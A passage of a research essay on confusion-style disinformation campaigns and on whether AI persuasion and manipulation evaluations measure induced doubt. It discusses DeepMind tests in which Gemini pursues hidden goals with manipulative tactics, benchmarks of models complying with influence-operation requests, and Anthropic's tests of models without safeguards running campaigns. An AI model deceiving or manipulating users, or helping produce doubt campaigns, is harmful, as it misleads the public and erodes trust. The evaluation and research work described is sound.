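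Ordinary coverage of misinformation reduced belief in true claims almost as much as in false ones. Telling people that misinformation is not widespread did not lessen the drop in belief in true claims. The fact-checks did best, and in the United States they were the only posts that widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims. In Poland, ordinary coverage of misinformation narrowed that gap. None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong. Higham and colleagues criticise this kind of gap measure, so the results on the gap are less secure than those on belief.

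Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small increase in scepticism could do more harm than good, because most people encounter far more true news than false. That argument depends on the harm lasting, but when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both the good and the bad effects had disappeared. Most of the posts also had no effect on trust in institutions such as the media.

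In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested a warning about AI. They assigned 897 Canadians to watch a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation, a similar video on using them to make art, or no video. Participants then judged whether the events in four real news items and four AI-generated fakes had happened.

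The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16 percent, or roughly four percentage points, with no sign that the effect differed between real and fake news. Many viewers said the video scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe. The art video's effect was smaller and not statistically significant, but it also didn't differ significantly from the disinformation video's effect.

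The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The main test treated each person's eight answers as if they came from different people, which overstates its precision. When Tulin and colleagues instead calculated one response bias score per person, the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment also couldn't have shown much loss of discernment, because even people who watched no video could barely tell the real items from the fakes.

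These studies measured what people said, but Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, also measured what people did. In early 2025 the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* invited its readers to take a quiz, and 17,199 did, nearly all of them subscribers. Half were asked which pictures AI had generated and got 28 percent of the questions right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. The others were asked where real pictures had been taken and got 88 percent right.

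The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The drop was 0.05 standard deviations in a July 2026 version of the analysis and 0.1 in the summary of a working paper by Campante and colleagues. But quiz takers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5 percent over the next three days, relative to the other group. After five months, the share still subscribing was 1.1 percentage points higher among quiz takers, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

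Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose news by its relative value. If fakes make every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can filter out some of them, readers may trust the newspaper less but need it more. The researchers found no difference between people who thought the picture-location quiz was hard and those who thought it was easy, which counts against the rival explanation that any hard quiz makes people feel ignorant and read more.

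Visits to the newspaper rose, though an investigator who had asked only about trust would have predicted that readers would leave. The extra visits came from heavy readers, and light readers showed no change. The participants already trusted the newspaper almost completely. Someone without a trusted source might respond to the same doubt by giving up on news.

All three studies show that alarm about false information can make people more sceptical even when there is no campaign. A health agency that suspects someone of spreading doubt about a vaccine would therefore do better to correct the specific claim than to warn that the internet is full of lies.

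### How many people real networks reached

Outside researchers usually have to guess how many people saw a campaign, because only the platform has records of what appeared on each user's screen. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to get these records for *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*. They studied 49 networks that Meta had removed, whose operators had hidden their identities. Meta classed 13 as political operations and 36 as financially motivated, meaning they mostly used politics to attract clicks.

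Between June 2020 and February 2021, the networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook (15 percent of active users) and 3 million on Instagram (2 percent). Three of the networks accounted for over 70 percent of the people reached. One was run by Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, and the other two seem to have been run for money. Many networks failed almost completely, with eight reaching fewer than 1,000 people on Facebook.

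The successful networks relied on people outside them to share their posts. Rally Forge's posts reached 13.4 million people on Facebook, but only 1.3 million saw them directly from its own accounts. The rest saw them only through outsiders' shares. Across all the networks, fewer than 6 percent of the Facebook users who saw a post shared it.

Exposure was lighter than these totals suggest. A post counted as seen once it had been on the screen for a quarter of a second. The average Facebook user whom the networks reached saw fewer than five of their posts in eight months, and about 1 percent of active users accounted for half of all the views. Appel and colleagues also had detailed data on volunteers. Among those who saw any network content in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3 percent of the political posts they saw. But the figures exclude comments, which Rally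 Forge used heavily, and any network that Meta failed to catch.

The researchers also surveyed 72,962 volunteers to study how the posts affected people. Only two networks, one from Kosovo and one from North Macedonia, had reached enough of them to study. People who had seen these networks' posts were worse at telling true from false information, but this association largely disappeared when the researchers adjusted for existing differences between people who had and hadn't seen them. For example, people who distrusted the media were more likely both to click on the North Macedonian network's posts and to doubt the election.

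Appel and colleagues warn against concluding from these results either that the networks' posts had an effect or that they had none, because differences they didn't measure could easily have changed the results. The adjusted estimates also point in different directions. People who saw the North Macedonian network's posts had slightly less faith in the election, a difference just short of statistical significance, while those who clicked on or otherwise engaged with them had significantly more. The researchers measured discernment, belief that the election was legitimate, and clicks on partisan news, but not whether the posts left people unsure or reduced their trust in news, so they might have missed any confusion the posts caused.

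### Rating a campaign by how far it spreads

Most investigators have no access to data like Meta's. Many instead use the Breakout Scale, which the disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo published in 2020. It rates an operation by how far its messages spread beyond the accounts that first posted them.

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| One | The messages stayed in one community on one platform |
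| Two | They spread to other communities on one platform, or appeared on several platforms without spreading |
| Three | They spread on several platforms but not to the mainstream media |
| Four | Mainstream media repeated them |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplified them |
| Six | They led to a change of policy or other concrete action, or called for violence |

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. One group, which OpenAI calls "Tech and Tariffs", wrote comments and drew cartoons criticising American trade and technology policy, and fake accounts on X posted them. Connected accounts falsely claimed that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI put the operation in Category One because most of the posts it found had received little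 or no response. The other group posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI found no sign that this group's messages had spread meaningfully either.

OpenAI has reason to prefer low ratings, because the operators used its product, but anyone can check the public counts of likes and shares. OpenAI's findings fit those of Appel and colleagues, who also found many networks that reached hardly anybody. They also support the argument that making text easy to produce does not bring it readers, since the operators could generate comments in bulk, in several languages, and still had no audience.

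The scale helps an investigator decide which operation to look at first, but it measures spread, not effect. If a newspaper quotes a false story to debunk it, the operation may move up to Category Four even if no reader believes the story. Publicity from investigators can also raise an operation's category, since an alarmed report about a Category One operation may bring it more readers than its operators did.

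Confusion campaigns can also do harm that the scale doesn't measure. If the factory owner's thirty accounts each gave a different explanation for the dead fish, and none of the explanations spread, an investigator who treated the accounts as unconnected would put each in Category One. But a resident who saw six of them might well conclude that nobody knows what happened. The scale also leaves out influence through chatbots and the hours that fact-checkers and regulators lose.

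### Whether small effects could be hidden

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. As Tulin and colleagues summarise their case, AI is unlikely to increase the quantity, quality or personalisation of disinformation. Tulin and colleagues also cite later evidence that AI has increased the scale of some propaganda, which weakens the claim about quantity. But the three researchers also argue that supply was never the main constraint, because people have limited time, most of them get their news from familiar outlets, and those who read false stories often go looking for them.

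Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied exposure to Russian accounts during the 2016 American election. They combined surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users with records of what the accounts those users followed had posted. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or voting. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) likewise found no sign that interacting with the agency's accounts in late 2017 had changed Americans' political attitudes.

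This is good evidence against large persuasive effects. The usual reply is that a confusion campaign wouldn't produce them. It might instead make a great many people slightly less sure of things or slightly less trusting, and studies of this size would miss that. The arithmetic supports the reply. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, an experiment needs roughly

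*n* = 16 / *d*²

people in each group. A difference of 0.2, about the size of the liar's dividend, requires 400 people per group. A difference of 0.05, the smaller estimate of the fall in trust after the newspaper's quiz, requires 6,400, and one of 0.02 requires 40,000. Appel and colleagues had 1,067 volunteers who had seen the North Macedonian network's posts and for whom they could measure discernment. Even if exposure had been random, and however many other people they had for comparison, they could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.09 or more.

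Small effects matter only if they add up, and this depends on how long they last. Suppose that each month of a campaign lowers trust by *e* standard deviations and that a share *r* of the accumulated loss survives from one month to the next. The total loss then approaches

*e* / (1 − *r*).

If *e* is 0.01 and half of the loss survives each month, trust falls by at most 0.02 standard deviations, however long the campaign lasts. If 95 percent survives, the loss approaches 0.2. The little evidence available supports the sceptics, since the effects that Hoes and colleagues found disappeared within a week. In a February 2026 survey of a different sample, Campante and colleagues found that the AI quiz made no difference to concern about misinformation. But these studies tested two Facebook posts or one quiz rather than years of contradictory stories, and nobody has measured how long the effects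 of a real confusion campaign last.

The reply also makes it hard to test whether campaigns do harm, because after each study that finds no effect, anyone can say the effect was too small or too diffuse to detect. To make their claim testable, people who say campaigns do harm would have to specify beforehand which people should change, in what way, by how much and for how long. They might predict, for example, that six months of exposure lowers trust in a country's public health agency by at least 0.05 standard deviations. If a large enough study then estimated a fall of 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.02 either way, they would have to give up that prediction.

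Such a study would need more people whom a campaign had reached. Appel and colleagues suggest recruiting people who are likely to be exposed and following them for longer. The study would also need random assignment, because the people campaigns reach differ from everyone else in many ways. In experiments during the 2020 election, consenting Facebook users saw less from the deceptive networks when Meta removed shared posts from their feeds or showed posts chronologically. But these changes also altered much else that people saw, and too few participants had seen network content for the researchers to separate the effects. A platform could instead hide a known network's posts, and nothing else, from a random half of its users. But it would knowingly leave the other half exposed to deception, which is hard to justify for longer than the short time the platform needs to investigate.

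If a campaign changes what newspapers print and what neighbours tell each other, it will also affect people who never saw its posts. Randomly assigning individuals would still miss this harm, because people who saw the posts and people who didn't would look alike. Researchers would then have to compare whole communities, such as towns or language groups that a campaign reached at different times, and check whether trust and the share of "don't know" answers changed in each one when the campaign arrived.

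Researchers would also need to record when the news reported the campaign. Eady and colleagues suggested that Russia's largest effect in 2016 may have been to convince Americans that its campaign had worked. If trust falls only after journalists expose a campaign, the coverage may have caused the fall, not the posts.

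## Whether persuasion tests of language models register confusion

Researchers can easily randomize who talks to a language model, which they can rarely do with exposure to a real campaign. AI developers and academics run such experiments to measure how persuasive a model is, and a developer may take a low score as a sign that the model is safe to release. But a low score is reassuring about confusion only if the test can detect people becoming unsure.

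### How a persuasion test works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could persuade residents that hot weather killed the fish in the river. Each resident rates how much she agrees with this claim, from 0 to 100. She then chats with the model, which has instructions to argue for the claim, and rates her agreement again. Other residents, picked at random, chat with a model about an unrelated subject. If the final ratings average 62 in the group that read the arguments and 53 in the other, the persuasive effect is 9 points.

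The comparison group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, and the choice of comparison determines what the effect means. If that group reads a one-sided leaflet, the result shows only how much more persuasive the model is than the leaflet.

Many tests involve only language models, with one playing the resident and sometimes another judging how persuasive the text was. These tests are cheap enough to run on many models, and researchers can use them to study things it would be wrong to try on people, such as fraud. But a simulated resident may not react as a real one would, and the judging model's rating can't show that anyone changed their mind.

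### Persuading people with many claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. The models tried several strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Presenting plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

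About 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right when told to use facts and evidence, and 78 percent otherwise. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a Llama model told to make up information was less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce 25 claims instead of ten runs out of accurate ones.

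A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the change in their opinions. If a campaign repeated such a conversation every month, and people retained the same share each time, the total effect would level off at about 1.6 to 1.7 times the effect of one conversation.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the importance of volume more directly. Its 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

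Next, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still lost to it, by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words a message and made it take about 92 seconds over each, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, the study doesn't show which mattered more.

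These studies are good evidence that a lot of plausible text can change people's opinions. But because every claim in a conversation supported the same position, the studies can't show whether many contradictory claims confuse people. The psychology experiments behind the firehose model can't show this either.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Political opinions are seldom simply true or false, so the experiments on them can't show whether a model persuades people of falsehoods as easily as truths. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). They added a fourth, with 1,272 people, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued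 for or against it. About 91 percent of the theories were false.

Belief in the theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed argued for it, and fell by an average of 12.1 points when that version argued against it. The ordinary version was about as persuasive as the altered one in both directions. The study had no comparison group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated.

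Although the averages were similar, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that arguing for a theory convinced many people that it might have some merit, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it more fully.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information reduced its effect to 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, but hardly reduced it when it argued against one. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try. In others, it misled people with true claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief rose by about 5 points. A fact-checker checking each claim would have found little to object to, as with the studies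 the tobacco industry selected.

Costello and colleagues chose unsure participants so that they could fairly compare arguments for and against, but someone who starts at 50 can't become any less sure. Their experiments therefore measure how people become more certain and can't measure the loss of certainty that a confusion campaign aims to cause. Costello and colleagues leave how well a model could sow doubt in sceptics to future work.

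### Manipulating more often without persuading more

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. For about a third of them, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. For another third, it had the hidden goal but instructions not to deceive people or invent information. The rest turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

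The table compares the odds of each outcome with the odds for people who read the cards, so a value of 1 means the model did no better than the cards.

| Subject | Belief strengthened, told to manipulate | Belief strengthened, goal only | Changed sides, told to manipulate | Changed sides, goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 | 1.39 | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Investments | 4.76 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 3.05 |
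| Supplements | 1.04 | 0.73 | 1.42 | 0.79 |

In the policy studies, 46 percent of the people the goal-only model tried to persuade changed sides, compared with 31 percent of those who read cards. The poor results on supplements may be partly due to the cards, which were presented as other users' reviews and worked unusually well. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country may not predict results elsewhere.

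The researchers also used a language model to count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy, though explicit instructions did make the model more effective on supplements and at strengthening beliefs about investments. The frequency of manipulative tactics is therefore an unreliable guide to how often a model succeeds in influencing beliefs.

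Two of the eight tactics on the list involve doubt. One is making people doubt information from those around them, including institutions such as the news media. The other is making them doubt their own perception or memory. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model cast doubt on their sources, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. These are correlations, and the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues counted attempts to create doubt but did not measure whether people became more doubtful.

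The counts are uncertain. The language model that did the counting was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate, as judged by human coders, on a set with many borderline cases. When other language models played the participants, the share of manipulative replies rose to 64.5 percent with explicit instructions and 22.3 percent without. The researchers think the shares probably rose because simulated participants behave differently from real ones.

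### Automated tests that disagree

If persuasiveness were a single ability, different tests should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published automated methods and ran them on the same 15 models. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

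where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places in two rankings (the formula assumes no ties). The result is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The average correlation among the eight reliable methods was 0.25. With 15 models, this means that a model's places in two rankings typically differ by 5.3 (root mean square), compared with 6.1 for unrelated rankings. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Much of the agreement came from the small models, which usually ranked near the bottom. Among the five models that the researchers ran through their providers' services, which included the most capable ones, the average correlation was 0.00, though five models are too few for a precise estimate.

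Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero because they persuaded nobody. Claude Fable 5.1 was one of the two best models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but one of the two worst on all three reliable tests of manipulation. In one of these, a game in which the model had to trick someone into saying a codeword, it refused to play at all. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

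Models sometimes refuse in a way that is harder to spot, by correcting the false claim they were asked to support. In one test that asked for a paragraph supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol did this 64 percent of the time. When it did support the claim, it convinced the simulated reader in 91 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for the median model. So a model with a low score may be unwilling to manipulate people rather than bad at it, and an operator who got around the refusals would have a very persuasive model. Measuring how willing models are to help influence operations requires a separate test.

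All nine tests instruct the model to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday requests for advice and information, and compared models with and without such instructions. Without the instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 replies still contained at least one persuasive technique, most often an appeal to logic. But a definition that covers nearly every reply can't distinguish the harmful ones, and the researchers did not measure whether users became more or less certain.

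### Whether becoming unsure would count

Dementaviciute and colleagues describe their nine tests in enough detail to check what each would record if a reader became unsure.

| Test | Who reads the text | Messages from the model | Direction | What earns a score | Would becoming unsure count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | One simulated person | 5 | Eat less meat | Change in stated intention | Only as a step towards the goal |
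| Mislead Debate | Two simulated debaters | 2 | A chosen wrong answer | Debaters who adopt that answer | No |
| Subjective Opinion | One simulated person | 4 | Support a claim | Change on a five-point scale | Only as a step towards the goal |
| Rationale | A judge | 1 | Prefer a chosen argument | Wins against a GPT-4 text | No |
| False Claim | One simulated person | 1 | A chosen false answer | Replies containing that answer | No |
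| Benign Request | One simulated person and a judge | Up to 10 | Agree to a harmless request | The judge's rating | Only if the judge rewards wavering |
| MakeMePay | One simulated person | Up to 10 | Donate money | Dollars donated | No |
| MakeMeSay | One simulated person | Up to 15 | Say a codeword | Codewords said without noticing the trick | No |
| Rewrite Text | A scoring program | 1 | Whatever the original text argues | Rated improvement on the original | No |

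In False Claim, a reader who knew the right answer and now replies "I don't know" counts as a failure for the model, though the factory owner would consider it a success. In Reduce Meat and Subjective Opinion, a model would score better for moving an opponent to the middle of the scale but worse for moving a supporter there.

The tests on people have a similar problem. Suppose one resident moves from 20 to 50 after talking to a model that argues for the hot weather explanation, and another moves from 80 to 50.

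| Method of scoring | From 20 to 50 | From 80 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, as in the experiments on politics and conspiracy theories | +30 | −30 |
| Google DeepMind's rule for public policy | Did not change sides | Belief not strengthened |
| Google DeepMind's rule for supplements | Changed sides | Belief not strengthened |

Both residents are now as unsure as the scale allows, but none of these methods records this uncertainty. The two changes cancel out in an average. The DeepMind rules count a final answer of exactly 50 as changing sides on supplements but not on policy. The policy rule also counts a move from 49 to 51 as changing sides, but not a move from 10 to 49.

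Confusion can appear in the results as persuasion. Suppose that 100 residents all start at 20. A model that moves 15 of them to 80 raises the average by 9 points, and so does a model that moves 30 of them to 50. In the second case, nobody has adopted the explanation, and 30 people no longer know what to think. In the experiments with debaters, 48 percent of the people who at first opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, so much of that effect was real conversion, but this figure doesn't show how many of the others ended in the middle.

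Other gaps come from the design of the tests. Nearly all the tests involve one persuader, one target and one chosen conclusion, so they can't show what happens when thirty sources offer thirty explanations. They also make it hard for participants to give up on finding the truth or to check other sources. DeepMind's tests required at least five exchanges with the model, and the policy studies didn't allow participants to leave the browser window.

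Persuasion tests also mostly fail to measure harm to bystanders. Costello and colleagues came closest in their fourth experiment. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after talking with a model. When the model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the model argued for it, that share rose by no more than 9 points with any of the four models tested. These results are encouraging, but the researchers rated each post only on a scale from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). A post complaining that nobody can know what to believe has no obvious place on that scale, though it might be what a confusion campaign is meant to produce.

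These tests can detect some confusion. False Claim and Mislead Debate use questions with known answers, and a reader who abandons the right answer for the chosen wrong one has lost knowledge. The tests would detect more confusion if researchers also asked every question beforehand and counted everyone who gave up the right answer, whatever they said afterwards.

Existing data may also contain unreported evidence of confusion. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for ratings before and after each conversation, and they have published their code and replication materials. A researcher could count how many people in each group moved from a firm opinion to a rating between 40 and 60. The comparison group would show how many would have done so anyway, and with tens of thousands of participants, even a fairly small difference should be detectable.

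It is hard to tell whether a rating of 50 reflects confusion. Someone who gives that rating on a question of tax policy may have weighed both sides carefully, and the question has no correct answer. The conspiracy experiments asked about factual claims, but their participants started out unsure. Neither dataset includes many people who began sure of a well-supported finding, the group that a campaign of manufactured doubt tries to reach.

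The published scores from persuasion tests therefore miss confusion, but the underlying data capture some of it. Reanalysis could recover individual participants' uncertainty, but not the effects of contradictory sources, abandoned searches or other people's wasted time, because the experiments never created the conditions for those effects.

### What developers and regulators require

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April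 2026, still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk.

Making many people unsure could count as changing their beliefs, but the company applies the definition more narrowly. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls the capability level exploratory and says it concerns direct interactions between people and AI. The factory owner's readers read articles he generated with a model and never talk to one themselves. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study, the basis for the company's tests, doesn't assess the use of models to produce material for influence campaigns and only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

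OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, the document that guides its decisions about whether a model is safe to release. Persuasion was one of the four risk categories in the original version, and two of the nine automated tests, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, come from that period. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those investigations can catch a confusion campaign, as the reports on the Burke Institute and on Chinese accounts show, but only after the model is in use.

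The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices that cause significant harm or are likely to. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further for the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and explicitly includes the targeting of large populations.

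Neither DeepMind's definition nor the EU's mentions confusion or flooding. Both also give developers considerable freedom to choose tests, which matters when the tests give such different results. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest DeepMind framework, criticizes it for still relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. Dementaviciute and colleagues advise regulators to ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. A regulator concerned about manufactured doubt should also ask what score the model would have received if everyone it talked to had ended up unsure. The EU's wording seems broad enough to justify that question, since a campaign that makes millions of people doubt a well-supported finding has distorted their beliefs even without giving them new ones.

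## Designing a test of a model's capacity to confuse

Suppose the factory owner asks a language model for thirty articles that each explain the dead fish differently. His plan could fail because the model refuses, because nobody finds the articles believable, or because residents read them and still conclude that solvent killed the fish. A developer therefore needs separate tests of whether its model will write such articles, whether it can make them believable, and whether they confuse readers. A reassuring result on one test doesn't answer the other two questions.

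### Whether the model will help

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measures willingness with claims from live campaigns. Its software collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets, officials and covert websites linked to Russia, China and Iran, then extracts specific allegations and removes duplicates. A language model rates from 1 to 10 how much harm each allegation would do if it were false and many people believed it, and another model checks whether it is true. The benchmark uses only claims rated very harmful, and the scores leave out any that the check found to be true. The claims change every week, so a developer can't do well just by training a model to refuse the old ones.

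Each model receives every claim four times, in requests that range from simply asking for a social media post to asking the model to play an influencer or campaigner. A judging model then classifies each response by whether it made the claim more harmful, kept it as it was, removed most of the harm or left the claim out. The first two outcomes count as compliance. The judging model's labels for compliance matched human labels 92.3 percent of the time.

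The table gives percentages for seven of the 17 models. The last column comes from a separate test with 50 uncontroversial statements, such as that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics.

| Model | Complied | Made claim more harmful | Wrote a post | Questioned claim | Complied, harmless statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 19.1 | 50.2 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2 | 0.5 | 55.8 | 80.8 | 70 |
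| Kimi K3 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 52.8 | 74.4 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 62.5 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8 | 1.5 | 82.7 | 11.2 | 98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6 | 4.2 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 96 |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7 | 62.2 | 99.9 | 3.7 | 96 |

The last column matters because a model may refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score partly because it is cautious about all political posts. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with requests for 96 percent of the harmless statements but only 18 percent of accurate statements critical of China, which looks like censorship. GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post, but in 35 percent of its responses it removed most of the harm from the claim.

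Each of the four requests gives the model a claim to support, and none is a request to create doubt. Some of the claims may leave readers unsure, but a post that replaced the claim with "nobody can really know" would probably count as a success for the model, because it would no longer contain the claim. The benchmark would also discard much of what a doubt campaign uses. For example, "Fish sometimes die in hot weather" is true and does little harm on its own, so it would fail both filters. Quelle and colleagues accept that a state can use a true claim harmfully, but their scores don't cover this.

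A test of willingness to create doubt could use pairs of requests. One would ask for an article presenting rival explanations of an event whose cause investigators have established, and the other for the same article about an event that nobody has explained. A model should help with the unexplained event and, for the explained one, make clear what investigators found. A model that refuses both requests is too cautious, and one that presents both events as unexplained has failed. The judge would need a new category for responses that present a settled question as open. The test should also include series of requests from one user, since any one of the factory owner's articles looks like an honest attempt to persuade.

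### Whether it can produce the material

As with the persuasion tests, a refusal doesn't show that a model is unable to do a task. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests in which the company asked its models to plan and run influence campaigns without human help. With their usual training and safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction. A test of ability therefore has to use a version without safeguards, which usually only the developer has.

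Such tests can also become too easy. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 without safeguards was still well below the level needed to run an influence operation by itself. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that this model, also without safeguards, scored in the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seemed saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate strong models. That is a fair reading, but it means we still don't know how capable the model is.

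A developer could test a model's capacity to confuse with a narrower task than running a whole campaign. The model would write documents about an invented event, and the developer would mix them with documents that people wrote from the same instructions. Reviewers who don't know which are which would rate each document's credibility, check it for sources that don't exist and note which explanation of the event it supports. The developer should report refusals separately, because a single score of 40 percent would hide the fact that a model refused 60 of 100 requests and wrote credible documents for the other 40.

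### An experiment with readers

Credible documents may still fail to confuse anyone, so the test needs human participants. They would try to find out what killed the fish in an invented river, using a closed website that contains only the study's documents. Because the river is invented, participants couldn't know the answer beforehand or look it up elsewhere, and any confusion they left with wouldn't be about a real river.

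Each participant first reads that a laboratory traced the deaths to solvent, then estimates how likely it is that solvent was the cause. This gives them a well-supported belief that they could lose. They can then do research for up to twenty minutes, stopping whenever they like. The researcher randomly assigns each participant to one of five collections of documents, which all include the same two accounts of the laboratory's test but otherwise differ. The percentages in the last column are invented.

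| Collection | Documents | Apart from the laboratory accounts | Answer "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, agreeing | 6 | 4 reliable documents | 10% |
| Long, agreeing | 30 | 28 reliable documents | 14% |
| Short, conflicting | 6 | 4 documents, each with a different wrong explanation | 20% |
| Long, conflicting | 30 | 28 documents, seven for each of four wrong explanations | 35% |
| Long, one-sided | 30 | 28 documents blaming hot weather | 18% |

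The same model should write all the documents, including the reliable ones, and keep them to similar lengths. Otherwise the collections would also differ in style.

Comparing the two agreeing collections isolates the effect of volume, which is 4 percentage points. Some people will lose patience with thirty documents even if all of them are right. The long conflicting collection produces 21 points more "don't know" answers than the long agreeing one, and since both have thirty documents, the difference comes from their content. The conflicting collection also produces 17 points more than the one-sided collection, which has the same amount of misleading text, so this difference comes from offering several wrong explanations instead of one.

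The researcher can also test whether conflict does more damage in long collections than in short ones. It adds 10 points in the short collections (20 − 10) and 21 in the long ones (35 − 14), a difference of 11 points. Part of this difference may arise because the two laboratory accounts are harder to find among thirty documents than among six. Hiding such accounts is one way a flood of text can confuse readers, but the researcher could separate this effect from that of conflict by adding a long conflicting collection with ten laboratory accounts.

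At the end, participants choose a cause or "don't know" and estimate the probability that solvent was responsible. The website records which documents they opened and when they stopped. The researcher can compare accuracy, estimated probability, "don't know" answers, and how long people searched before giving up. If the one-sided collection mostly produces wrong answers and the conflicting one mostly produces "don't know", the same model has persuaded the first group and confused the second.

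Payment can distort the answers. If a right answer earns £1 and anything else earns nothing, participants who want the most money should always guess. If "don't know" earns 50p instead, they should name a cause only when they are more than 50 percent sure of it.

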